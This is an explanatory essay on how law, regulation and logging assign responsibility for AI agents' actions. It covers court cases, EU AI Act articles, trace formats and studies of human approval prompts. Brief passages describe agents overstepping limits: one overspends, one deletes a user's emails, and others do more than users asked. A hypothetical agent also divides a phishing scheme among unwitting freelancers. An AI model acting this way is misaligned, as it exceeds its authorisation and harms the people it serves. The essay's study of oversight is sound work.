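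The majority judged B2C2's knowledge by Boonen's, from when he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. They included the time after he wrote it because a programmer might discover other people's mistakes and leave the program running to profit from them. Critics of the trial judge's similar approach had objected that nobody can know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority answered that Boonen didn't have to foresee this particular mistake. They asked whether he had written the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone mistaken would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running, and that he hadn't ruled out a genuine trade at that price. B2C2 therefore won its claim for breach of contract.

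Lord Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The next morning, Boonen himself emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought it made no difference whether the trader was imagined learning the facts before or during the trades, so his test doesn't require anyone to have known anything at the time. The majority thought this artificial, because the companies had chosen a way of trading that gave nobody a final chance to check the terms.

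### What if nobody chose the response?

The majority relied on B2C2's program being *deterministic*, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input, so they could trace the price back to the person who had put it there. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

This reasoning works in B2C2's case because Boonen had chosen the program's response himself. Determinism alone wouldn't be enough. Engineers can remove most of the chance from a language model by having it always choose the most likely token, but its developers still won't know what it will order. Nobody chose 1,200 air filters from Northgate the way Boonen chose his program's response. Determinism isn't necessary either, since a programmer whose program picks at random between two prices has approved both.

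Some of the majority's approach could still apply to the filter order. A developer can know that summaries tend to lose spending rules without knowing about this order, just as Boonen could have known about a kind of mistake without foreseeing a particular one. The majority also counted what the person running the program knew. If a supervisor at the manufacturer saw at step 12 that the agent was planning to overspend and let it continue, she knew before there was a contract. Without such a supervisor, a court might find only that the developer knew agents sometimes go wrong, as nearly every developer does.

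Mance's test would probably not help the manufacturer either. Northgate received an order for a large but believable quantity at $12 a filter, a little below its ordinary price. A reasonable supplier would not suspect a breakdown.

### A letter that nobody had decided to send

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official was involved in the process but hadn't made up his mind. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official called Celantano discussed payment with him, then typed details into a computer template. The system produced and sent a letter without Celantano reading it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive" of interest, by the end of January 2015.

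Pintarich borrowed money from a bank because of this letter and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and refused to cancel most of the interest. He argued that the office had already decided to cancel the interest and couldn't decide again.

Two of the three judges accepted that the natural reading of the letter supported Pintarich. But they held that a decision of this kind needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. No decision had therefore been made, even though the letter announced one. The majority admitted that this might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable, but thought such cases would be rare.

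Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that they would be rare, since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He thought the court should ask whether the official's conduct was part of the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's error, the tax office could hardly have claimed that it had made no decision. Under Kerr's test, the decision was made on the day the letter went out, even if nobody was thinking about the interest that day.

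Under the majority's rule, if a fully automated agent refused someone's application and no official had considered it, there might, oddly, be no decision to challenge. The majority left some room to avoid this result, because they accepted that their description might not fit every legal question. They discussed an earlier case in which two organisations had applied to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. By granting one application, the local council had also decided to refuse the other, even if nobody had separately considered refusing it. Parliament can also settle the matter in advance. Kerr cited a law on business names that treats a computer program's decisions as the agency's own.

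Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal in Pintarich in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). According to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, the tax office has since taken the view that cancelling interest requires both a mental process and communication of the result. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a more flexible meaning of "decision".

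### A score that all but settles a loan

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), found a decision at an earlier stage than most people would look for one. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

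The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient.

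The judges were partly concerned with who could explain the refusal. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain its score, and the bank couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court therefore found that SCHUFA, which had this information, had itself made a decision.

This test resembles using resampling to find a point of commitment, since both depend on how reliably an outcome follows an earlier event, and neither requires a mental state. By the court's reasoning, an agent that screens job applicants could make a decision when it gives someone a low rating at step 10, long before it sends the rejection. But a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the score made the difference, because banks might have refused many of the same people anyway. An engineer could test whether an agent's rating made the difference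 by changing it and rerunning the agent, but nobody can easily do the same with a bank.

One process can also contain more than one decision. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a case that Austria's data protection authority decided in 2025. A customer applied online to an Austrian energy supplier, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute because of a credit agency's score. The authority found that no human had taken part. It treated the agency's score and the supplier's screening as separate automated decisions with different legal consequences. The agency may no longer produce scores for such use without the customer's consent, but the authority accepted that the supplier's screening was necessary for entering into a contract.

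German courts have had to decide how strongly a lender must rely on a score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that courts of first instance have generally taken a broad view, and that one in Bamberg held in March 2025 that the score needn't be the only reason for a refusal. The next month, another regional court, LG München II (2025), dismissed a claim and held that an agency need not explain the logic of a score if there is no automated decision. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the court in Wiesbaden ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA had to explain the particular factors and weights behind a consumer's score of 85.96%.

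### What does a company know?

Companies have no minds either, but courts have long treated them as knowing and intending things. English courts traditionally did this by identifying a company with its *directing mind*, the few people at the top who control it. In Tesco v Nattrass (1971), Tesco had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price because the branch manager hadn't checked the shelves. The House of Lords overturned Tesco's conviction because the manager was too junior for his carelessness to count as the company's.

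This rule makes large companies hard to convict, since their leaders are seldom involved in the details. Parliament widened it in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company is now guilty of an economic crime such as fraud if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. Senior managers include people with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business. In its 2025 Crime and Policing Bill, the government proposed extending this to all crimes.

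The wider rule gives prosecutors more people to choose from, but one of those people must still have had the whole guilty mind at the right time. An American court went further in United States v. Bank of New England (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew it all. The appeal court approved this, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

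The obvious objection is that combining what several innocent people know doesn't create a guilty mind. A teller who sees the cheques but doesn't know the rule has done nothing wrong, and neither has a colleague who knows the rule but never sees the cheques. The bank may be at fault for not bringing the two together, but that fault is carelessness rather than knowledge. Also in 1987, an English court rejected a similar attempt to add up several people's faults in a case about the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, which killed 193 people. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to use collective knowledge to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

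The Bank of New England ruling is less extreme than it first appears. The prosecution also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully. The appeal court relied partly on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, and there was also evidence that some employees knew about the reporting requirement.

In the filter order, the finance manager knew the spending limit. Suppose a clerk in another department saw the order for $14,400 go out but didn't know about the limit. If a court added their knowledge together, it would treat the manufacturer as knowing that the order broke its own rule, even though no employee knew this. Employees would need to have both pieces of knowledge when the agent placed the order, but nobody would need to have connected them. If a court also counted everything in the company's files as knowledge, it would treat large companies as knowing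 almost everything.

### Intent without a human mind

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think such examples show that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never simply a report on someone's inner state. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), for instance, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to believe he was serious. Gervais and Nay would likewise let courts treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind the agent. They see no need to make AI systems legal persons.

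Gervais and Nay point out that American statutes already allow software to make electronic contracts that no human reviews. The decision to deploy the software supplies the necessary intent. That decision has a date, but it may come months before the contract and have nothing to do with its terms. Starting to use a purchasing agent in January may be enough to bind the manufacturer to an order in June. This is a little like tracing a drunk driver's fault back to the first drink, except that deploying an agent isn't wrong.

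This approach suits contracts because holding a company to an order doesn't condemn it. Criminal law is harder because if a court attributed an agent's apparent intention to the manager who deployed it, she could be guilty of intending something she had never thought of. Gervais and Nay recommend only a targeted use of criminal law, through offences of endangerment and recklessness. For recklessness, the prosecution would still have to show that someone knowingly took a serious risk, though she could have taken that risk when she deployed the agent.

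Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* instead tries to define intent in a way that can be tested in an algorithm. Roughly, an algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can foresee that its action may cause the result, and is aiming at that result. Ashton gives separate definitions for results that are a means to something else, for side effects that are almost certain to follow, and for *ulterior intent*, where the algorithm does one thing in order to do another later, as a burglar breaks into a house in order to steal.

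These definitions do depend on the algorithm's state at a particular time, namely what it foresaw and aimed at when it acted. They don't require consciousness, and they leave open whether anyone should blame the algorithm. Under these definitions, the purchasing agent intended to buy 1,200 filters but didn't intend to break the limit, because it couldn't foresee doing so once the rule was no longer in its context. The definitions are easiest to apply to an algorithm with an explicit goal and explicit predictions about the effects of its actions. An investigator can't read either directly from a language model, and the model's written reasoning may not show what influenced its choice.

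Another worry is that an AI agent could divide a harmful plan among helpers who don't know what they are part of. When a human acts through such a helper, called an *innocent agent*, the law treats the planner as if they had acted themselves. In R v Michael (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and a young child gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder. The conviction required intention, which she had when she handed over the bottle.

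Suppose a company tells an AI agent to win back customers from a competitor. The agent hires one freelancer to collect the names of the competitor's staff, another to write an urgent-sounding message and a third to send it. The message tricks the staff into revealing their passwords. If a manager intended this, she is in much the same position as the mother. If nobody did, the only plan was the agent's, and the agent isn't a person a court can convict. Combining what the freelancers knew would not help much, because it's possible that none of them knew what the passwords were for.

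### Holding someone liable without finding a decision

Some rules avoid these problems because they don't depend on what anyone had in mind. Gervais and Nay cite Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. Ayres and Balkin explain that the law can ascribe an intention to such agents, but can also hold people to a standard of behaviour, usually what is reasonable. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a customer relied on an airline chatbot's incorrect advice that he could claim a discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal didn't need to decide when the chatbot, or anyone at Air Canada, had settled on the wrong answer.

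*Strict liability* goes further, because the defendant can be liable even if she took reasonable care. For example, a manufacturer may have to pay for injuries from a defective product. A revised EU directive extends this kind of liability to software in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The directive wouldn't help with the filter order, since it protects people rather than companies and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

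*Vicarious liability* makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But usually the employee must have committed a wrong and had any state of mind that the wrong requires. So treating AI agents as employees would not be enough to extend the rule to them. Legislators could make companies liable whenever an agent does something that would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it, but for fraud and other deliberate wrongs, courts would still have to decide what the agent intended. Legislators could avoid that question by making companies liable for specified harms regardless of the agent's intent.

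Such rules work well for deciding who pays, and they give companies a reason to prevent harm in ways that a court might not think to require. But they treat a company that sets up an agent to cheat its customers the same as one whose agent cheats them despite careful precautions, though the two deserve very different treatment. Punishing individuals without proof of a guilty mind can also be unjust. In Morissette v. United States (1952), which Gervais and Nay discuss, a man collected rusting bomb casings from an air force range, thinking that the government had abandoned them, and sold them as scrap. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge hadn't let the jury consider whether he meant to steal.

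Companies may also learn less about what went wrong. If a company has to pay for every unauthorised order, its lawyers have little reason to find out whether the agent lost the rule at step 9 or read it and ignored it. Its engineers would still want to know, because a better summary would help only if the rule had been lost.

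## Which laws, standards and logs assume that there is a decision point?

Other rules apply before anything goes wrong. They require companies to keep records, monitor their AI systems or have a person approve certain steps. Some of these rules apply only if someone or something makes a decision. Others concern events, outputs or a system's behaviour over months, and would work just as well if agents never had decision points.

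The most detailed rules are in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that is strictest about "high-risk" systems. Companies must keep technical documentation for these systems and enable human oversight of them (Vogel, 2026, *AI Act Update*). A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, or because its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, which include employment, education and law enforcement. These rules would cover an agent that sorts job applications, but not the purchasing agent, because buying air filters isn't one of the eight areas.

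Companies don't have to follow the high-risk rules yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. The regulation didn't reword the four articles that matter most here, which cover event logging (Article 12), human oversight (Article 14) and keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26). But it lets the European Commission relax Articles 12, 14 and 19 for products that other EU laws regulate equally well. It mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

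The Commission publishes the official text of *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*, and the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces *Article 19*. In these articles, a *provider* is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses it. Their requirements concern several different things:

| What the rule is about | Main requirement | Does it need a decision? |
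|---|---|---|
| Events | Systems can log events automatically, and companies keep the logs (12, 19, 26) | No |
| Outputs | Overseers can interpret an output and disregard, override or reverse it (14) | No |
| The system over time | Deployers monitor the system and can stop it (14, 26) | No |
| What people do with an output | Two people confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it (14) | Yes, or an action, by the deployer |
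| Decisions about people | Deployers tell people that they are subject to the system (26) | Yes |

### Logging events

Under Article 12, logs should help people notice when a system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, follow how it performs once it is on the market, and monitor it in use. The word "decision" doesn't appear in the article, and the Act doesn't define an "event". A retrieval, a summary or a new plan could be a relevant event for these purposes, whether or not anyone would call it a decision.

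The article lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. These systems' logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. They needn't include when the system settled on a match.

Article 12 does make a weaker assumption, that whatever matters will show up in events. Suppose a hiring agent saves notes after each task and reads them before the next, and over six months the notes come to favour applicants from a few universities. The log may contain every note, but perhaps no single note changed the system substantially. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It recommends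 that providers start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This inventory is more practical than a list of decisions, because a provider can identify an agent's tools without settling when it decides to use them. But it wouldn't reveal a gradual change in which applicants the agent prefers.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. With agents, control of the logs is often divided. An employer might hold a record of every tool call but only a summary of the model's reasoning, as Codex users do. Six months may also be too short for an applicant who begins to suspect discrimination a year later. The 2026 regulation helps a little by letting the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order some companies to retain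 data it needs to check compliance. This power covers, among others, most agents whose developer also built the underlying model.

### Overriding an output and stopping a system

Article 14 requires that overseers of a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly and choose to disregard, override or reverse it. The Act's definition of an AI system gives "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as examples of outputs, so a decision in this sense is something a system produces, like a prediction (the definition is reproduced in law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the hiring agent sends an applicant a rejection, an overseer can try to reverse it without knowing whether the agent decided at a particular moment, or when.

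The overseer still needs an output that she can see and assess. Suppose the agent receives 500 applications and its context fills up after it has read them. The scaffold has the model write a summary, which leaves out 40 applicants, and the agent then draws up a shortlist from the summary. If only the shortlist counts as output, the overseer can override it without learning that the summary left out 40 people. The model produced the summary too, but the system may never show it to anyone. The definition refers to outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and it is unclear whether that includes a summary that only the model reads.

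Other parts of Articles 14 and 26 avoid this difficulty because they concern the system's operation as a whole. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks, and must report serious incidents. The Act counts an incident as serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, such as a death, so a hospital would not have to find the decisive step in an agent's run before reporting that a patient had died. A stop button doesn't require a decision point either, although it has to work before the point of no return. Summer Yue stopped her agent only after it had deleted many of her emails.

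One requirement in Article 14 does depend on a particular moment. Deployers of remote biometric identification may not take any "action or decision" based on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. The decision here is the deployer's. If software at a stadium matches a visitor's face to a list of banned fans, two people must check the match before a guard turns the visitor away, but it doesn't matter when the software produced it. If an agent could lock the turnstile by itself, the stadium would have to build in a pause between the match and the locking so that two people could check the match first.

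### Rules about decisions that affect people

Article 26 requires deployers to inform people if a high-risk system in one of the sensitive areas makes, or helps make, decisions about them. The duty arises only if there is a decision, but it is broad because it also covers systems that assist. The employer must tell applicants about the hiring agent, whether the agent rejects people itself or ranks them for a manager. The employer doesn't have to work out which step of the run made the difference. Article 26 also forbids police to rely solely on the output of software that identifies people from recordings when they make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This rule works only if the police make a decision that a court can examine.

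A system's influence on decisions also affects whether it counts as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems in sensitive areas if they don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task. An employer might try to use this exemption by splitting its hiring agent into small programs that separately sort files, extract qualifications and rank the results. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that would make this harder. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines call for assessing complex and agentic systems as a whole. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, explains that the exemptions don't apply to a part of a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The guidelines aren't strictly binding, but they suit agents well because nobody has to find the program that decided. They still assume that the combined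 outputs influence some decision.

American states have also used decisions to limit what their rules cover. In 2025 California's privacy regulator adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make a "significant decision" about someone, one that provides or denies things such as a loan, housing, education, work or healthcare. From January 2027 these businesses must tell people about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered systems that were a substantial factor in a "consequential decision", which it defined with a similar list that also included insurance and legal services. California's rules are narrower because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

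Both definitions identify a decision mainly by its result. If a bank's agent turns down a loan, a court can see that someone was denied credit without finding out when in the run the agent made the choice. But a business can stay outside California's rules if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The rules don't assume that the agent has a decision point, but they encourage companies to create one for a human. For example, a company whose agent works through hundreds of steps without stopping has a reason to add a pause so that a manager can decide.

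Such definitions can fail for the 40 missing applicants. The agent never compared them with the others or rejected them, and no manager knew they existed. Their lawyer could argue that choosing a shortlist also means deciding to exclude everyone else, much as the Australian council refused one polo tournament by approving the other. The employer's lawyer could reply, like the majority in Pintarich, that nobody had reached any conclusion about these 40 people. In the EU, a court might read "decision" as broadly as the Court of Justice did in the SCHUFA case. The duty to inform people under Article 26 avoids much of this argument because it depends on what the system is used for. The employer should have told all 500 applicants about the agent, including those it later lost.

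### Checkpoints in Singapore and standards in the United States

In January 2026 Singapore launched a governance framework specifically for AI agents. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, developed the framework and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, updated it on 20 May 2026.

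FutureCIO reports that the framework asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints" at which a human must approve what an agent does. This might seem to assume that an agent decides at certain moments and that a person should be there when it does. But an organisation can choose a checkpoint because of what the next action would cost, without any view about when the agent settled on it. The manufacturer could require approval for any order above $10,000. If software outside the model enforced this, it would stop the filter order even though the agent itself had lost the rule. (How well people use such checkpoints is a separate matter.)

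Under the framework, organisations should also limit agents' powers in advance, including their autonomy and access to tools and data. These limits don't require a decision point in the run. If the purchasing agent's account could spend no more than $10,000 a day, the order would fail however the agent arrived at it.

The United States has no comparable federal framework for agents, but its standards institute, NIST, has begun work on technical standards. In February 2026 it published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which sets out plans to support industry-developed standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. It promised guidelines later, but the announcement doesn't specify what a log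 should contain or when a human should approve an action.

The work on identity and authorisation is the most relevant to accountability. It concerns which agent is acting, for whom, and with what permission. These questions apply to each action, regardless of when the agent chose it. Northgate, for example, could check that the purchasing agent was allowed to order for the manufacturer, but not whether the agent had forgotten a rule. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part in this work early, because the resulting standards may later affect procurement requirements and what supervisors expect. If they do, these voluntary standards could influence companies much as binding rules do.

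### What a trace contains

OpenTelemetry is a widely used format for recording what software does. It records a job as a *trace*, which consists of *spans*. Each span describes one operation and has a start time, an end time and a list of named fields. Spans can contain other spans, so a trace of an agent's run might have one span for the whole run, with shorter spans inside it for each model call, tool call and retrieval.

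OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out how to record model calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for agents. OpenTelemetry has not yet declared these conventions stable, and they have changed quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that an earlier version recorded each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced many entries that were hard to search. Newer versions can keep the messages together on the span for the model call. Version 1.40 added a span for retrievals, and 1.41 added a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning.

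The main fields are roughly as follows:

| Operation | Fields a log normally includes | Fields developers have to switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model, number of tokens read and written, why the model stopped | The messages the model read and wrote, its standing instructions, the tools available to it |
| Tool call | Name of the tool, an identifier for the call, any error | What the model sent to the tool, what came back |
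| Retrieval | Which data source the agent searched, how many documents it asked for | The search query, the documents found |

None of these operations is a decision. The format doesn't assume that a run contains one, but it doesn't help anyone find one either. The fields in the last column are optional partly because they can contain personal data or trade secrets and take up a lot of space. OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, describes the content of prompts and responses as opt-in. A company that leaves these fields off will have a record that an agent acted, but often not of what it did.

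### The filter order as a log would show it

Here is an invented log of the purchasing agent's run, shortened to its most important entries. The company has left the optional fields off.

| Step | What the log shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02, model call, 3,100 tokens read, 240 written | The request and the $10,000 rule |
| 3 | 09:00:31, retrieval from supplier files, no error | The search query and the two-year-old list |
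| 9 | 09:04:10, model call, 196,000 tokens read, 2,800 written | The summary, and the fact that it omits the rule |
| 10 | 09:05:02, model call, 5,700 tokens read, 410 written | The new plan to buy in bulk |
| 21 | 09:11:47, model call, 41,000 tokens read, 1,350 written, including 900 of reasoning | The supplier, the quantity, the price and the reasons for them |
| 22 | 09:12:20, tool call "place_order", no error | That the order came to $14,400 |

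An auditor with this log could tell to the second when the agent placed the order, but not what it bought. She could infer that something unusual happened at step 9, because the model read 196,000 tokens there and only 5,700 at the next step. An engineer would recognise this as compaction, but neither could tell that the summary had left out a rule. The log shows no error at any step because every operation worked as designed.

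If the company had switched on the optional fields, the auditor could search the log for the spending rule. She would find it in the model's input at step 9, but not in the summary the model wrote at that step or in any later input. No entry would record that the rule had been lost, so she would have to know to look for it. Someone who read only the steps around the purchase would see an agent carefully comparing discounts and no sign that a spending limit had ever applied.

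The old supplier list would be harder to notice. In OpenTelemetry's example of a retrieval record, each document has an identifier and a score, such as 0.95. The score typically shows how well a document matches the search, so a list of air filter suppliers could score highly even if it was old. To find the problem, the auditor would have to open the list and check its date. She would also have to search the company's files for the current list, which isn't in the log because the agent never retrieved it.

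Even the fuller log would show only when the agent announced its order and when it placed the order, not when the outcome became hard to change.

It isn't yet clear how much of this detail the AI Act will require for a high-risk system such as the hiring agent. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to record-keeping under the Act, but it isn't binding and is meant to help companies until Europe-wide technical standards are ready. Article 12 doesn't explicitly require companies to record prompts, summaries or retrieved documents. But it does require logs to help people identify risky situations, and it would be hard to argue that a list of token counts does this if a summary can drop 40 applicants. Keeping the list for six months wouldn't help, because it would never have contained the missing names.

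## Should overseers approve actions, watch the whole run, or reconstruct it later?

The auditor in the filter order reads the log three weeks after the company spent the money, and the log leaves out most of what she needs. A company that wants better oversight can have someone approve actions before the agent takes them, have someone watch the run as it happens, or keep a record full enough to reconstruct the run later. It can also combine these methods, which have different drawbacks and rest on different assumptions about how agents come to act.

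### What an approval gate has to assume

Like the checkpoints in Singapore's framework, an approval gate only requires a point after which the action can't be undone, so it can work even if the agent doesn't decide at any particular moment. Similarly, a bank can require a second signature on large payments without knowing when the first signer made up her mind.

The designer of the gate does have to work out which actions nobody can undo, but there may not be many. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million tool calls from customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about one in 125. A person could examine those calls much more carefully than she could examine all of them. The share may be higher in other kinds of work, because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier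 version. Anthropic also couldn't always tell real work from tests.

### How people use approval prompts

Most of the evidence about approvals comes from prompts that appear far more often than this. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before running commands or changing files. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

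Claude Code users who kept permission prompts on rarely refused one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an acceptance rate of 93%, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates alone don't show that users were careless.

A better test is to include a command that people ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

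Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about five in six testers approved the command early on. They had less at stake than developers working on their own projects. The prompts may also have been hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, they approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

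People did better in an experiment where the prompts described actions in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the wording caused the difference, but they show that people's performance when approving individual actions can vary widely.

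Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. Another group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. When the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions, and participants had approved most of those that went ahead. The comparison is less reliable because some of the group joined after random assignment had ended.

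Reviewers can also become more willing to approve an agent's work over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, but the researchers had no measure of its quality. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation because comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rates rose most. That pattern suggests habituation, but a reviewer with good reason to trust the code would also comment less.

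Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, especially when short of time. The paper suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting people approve actions they benefit from. For the filter order, the finance manager would then be a better approver than a workshop manager who wants the filters.

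According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they seem to read them. This is a reason to require approval for the plan at step 10 of the filter order.

### When every action looks harmless

Approving actions one at a time works only if the harm is visible in a single action. The agent that made 40 purchases of $300 went $2,000 over its monthly budget, but a manager who approved each purchase would have seen only a reasonable request for $300. If the approval prompt had also shown the running total, the manager would have seen the problem as soon as spending passed the limit.

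That works because spending can be added up and somebody had set a limit. For the hiring agent whose notes slowly come to favour applicants from a few universities, there is no total to show in a prompt. Permissions don't solve this either, since the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions.

Another option is to approve a whole class of actions before the run begins. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that with agents, an executive's real commitment may be to a policy of this kind, and that limits and ways to reverse actions may have to be in place before the agent starts. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the office supplies example well. The manager sets a limit of $10,000 a month once, and software enforces it. But she has to choose a specific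 limit, and Yan's participants mostly avoided that kind of choice.

### Watching a run as it happens

If harm can build up over many steps, it makes sense to watch the whole run. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue for continuous oversight of agents in public bodies. They interviewed six German officials from six agencies. Project teams there consulted data protection and other specialists when a particular event, perhaps a new project or a new kind of data, required it. Once the specialists had approved, people generally didn't treat oversight as ongoing.

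Schmitz and colleagues argue that agents produce events too often for overseers to be consulted about each one, because each consultation already takes so long. They would give much of the responsibility to the staff who use the agents, and keep some central supervision.

Officials also told Schmitz and colleagues that staff outside digital units were often overworked, had few digital skills, and saw such extra duties as a burden. The interviews are better evidence of problems with occasional approval than of benefits from continuous oversight, which the study did not test. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) found no studies of agents among the papers it reviewed. It also warns that findings about people who check a chatbot's answers don't carry over to agents that act without review at each step.

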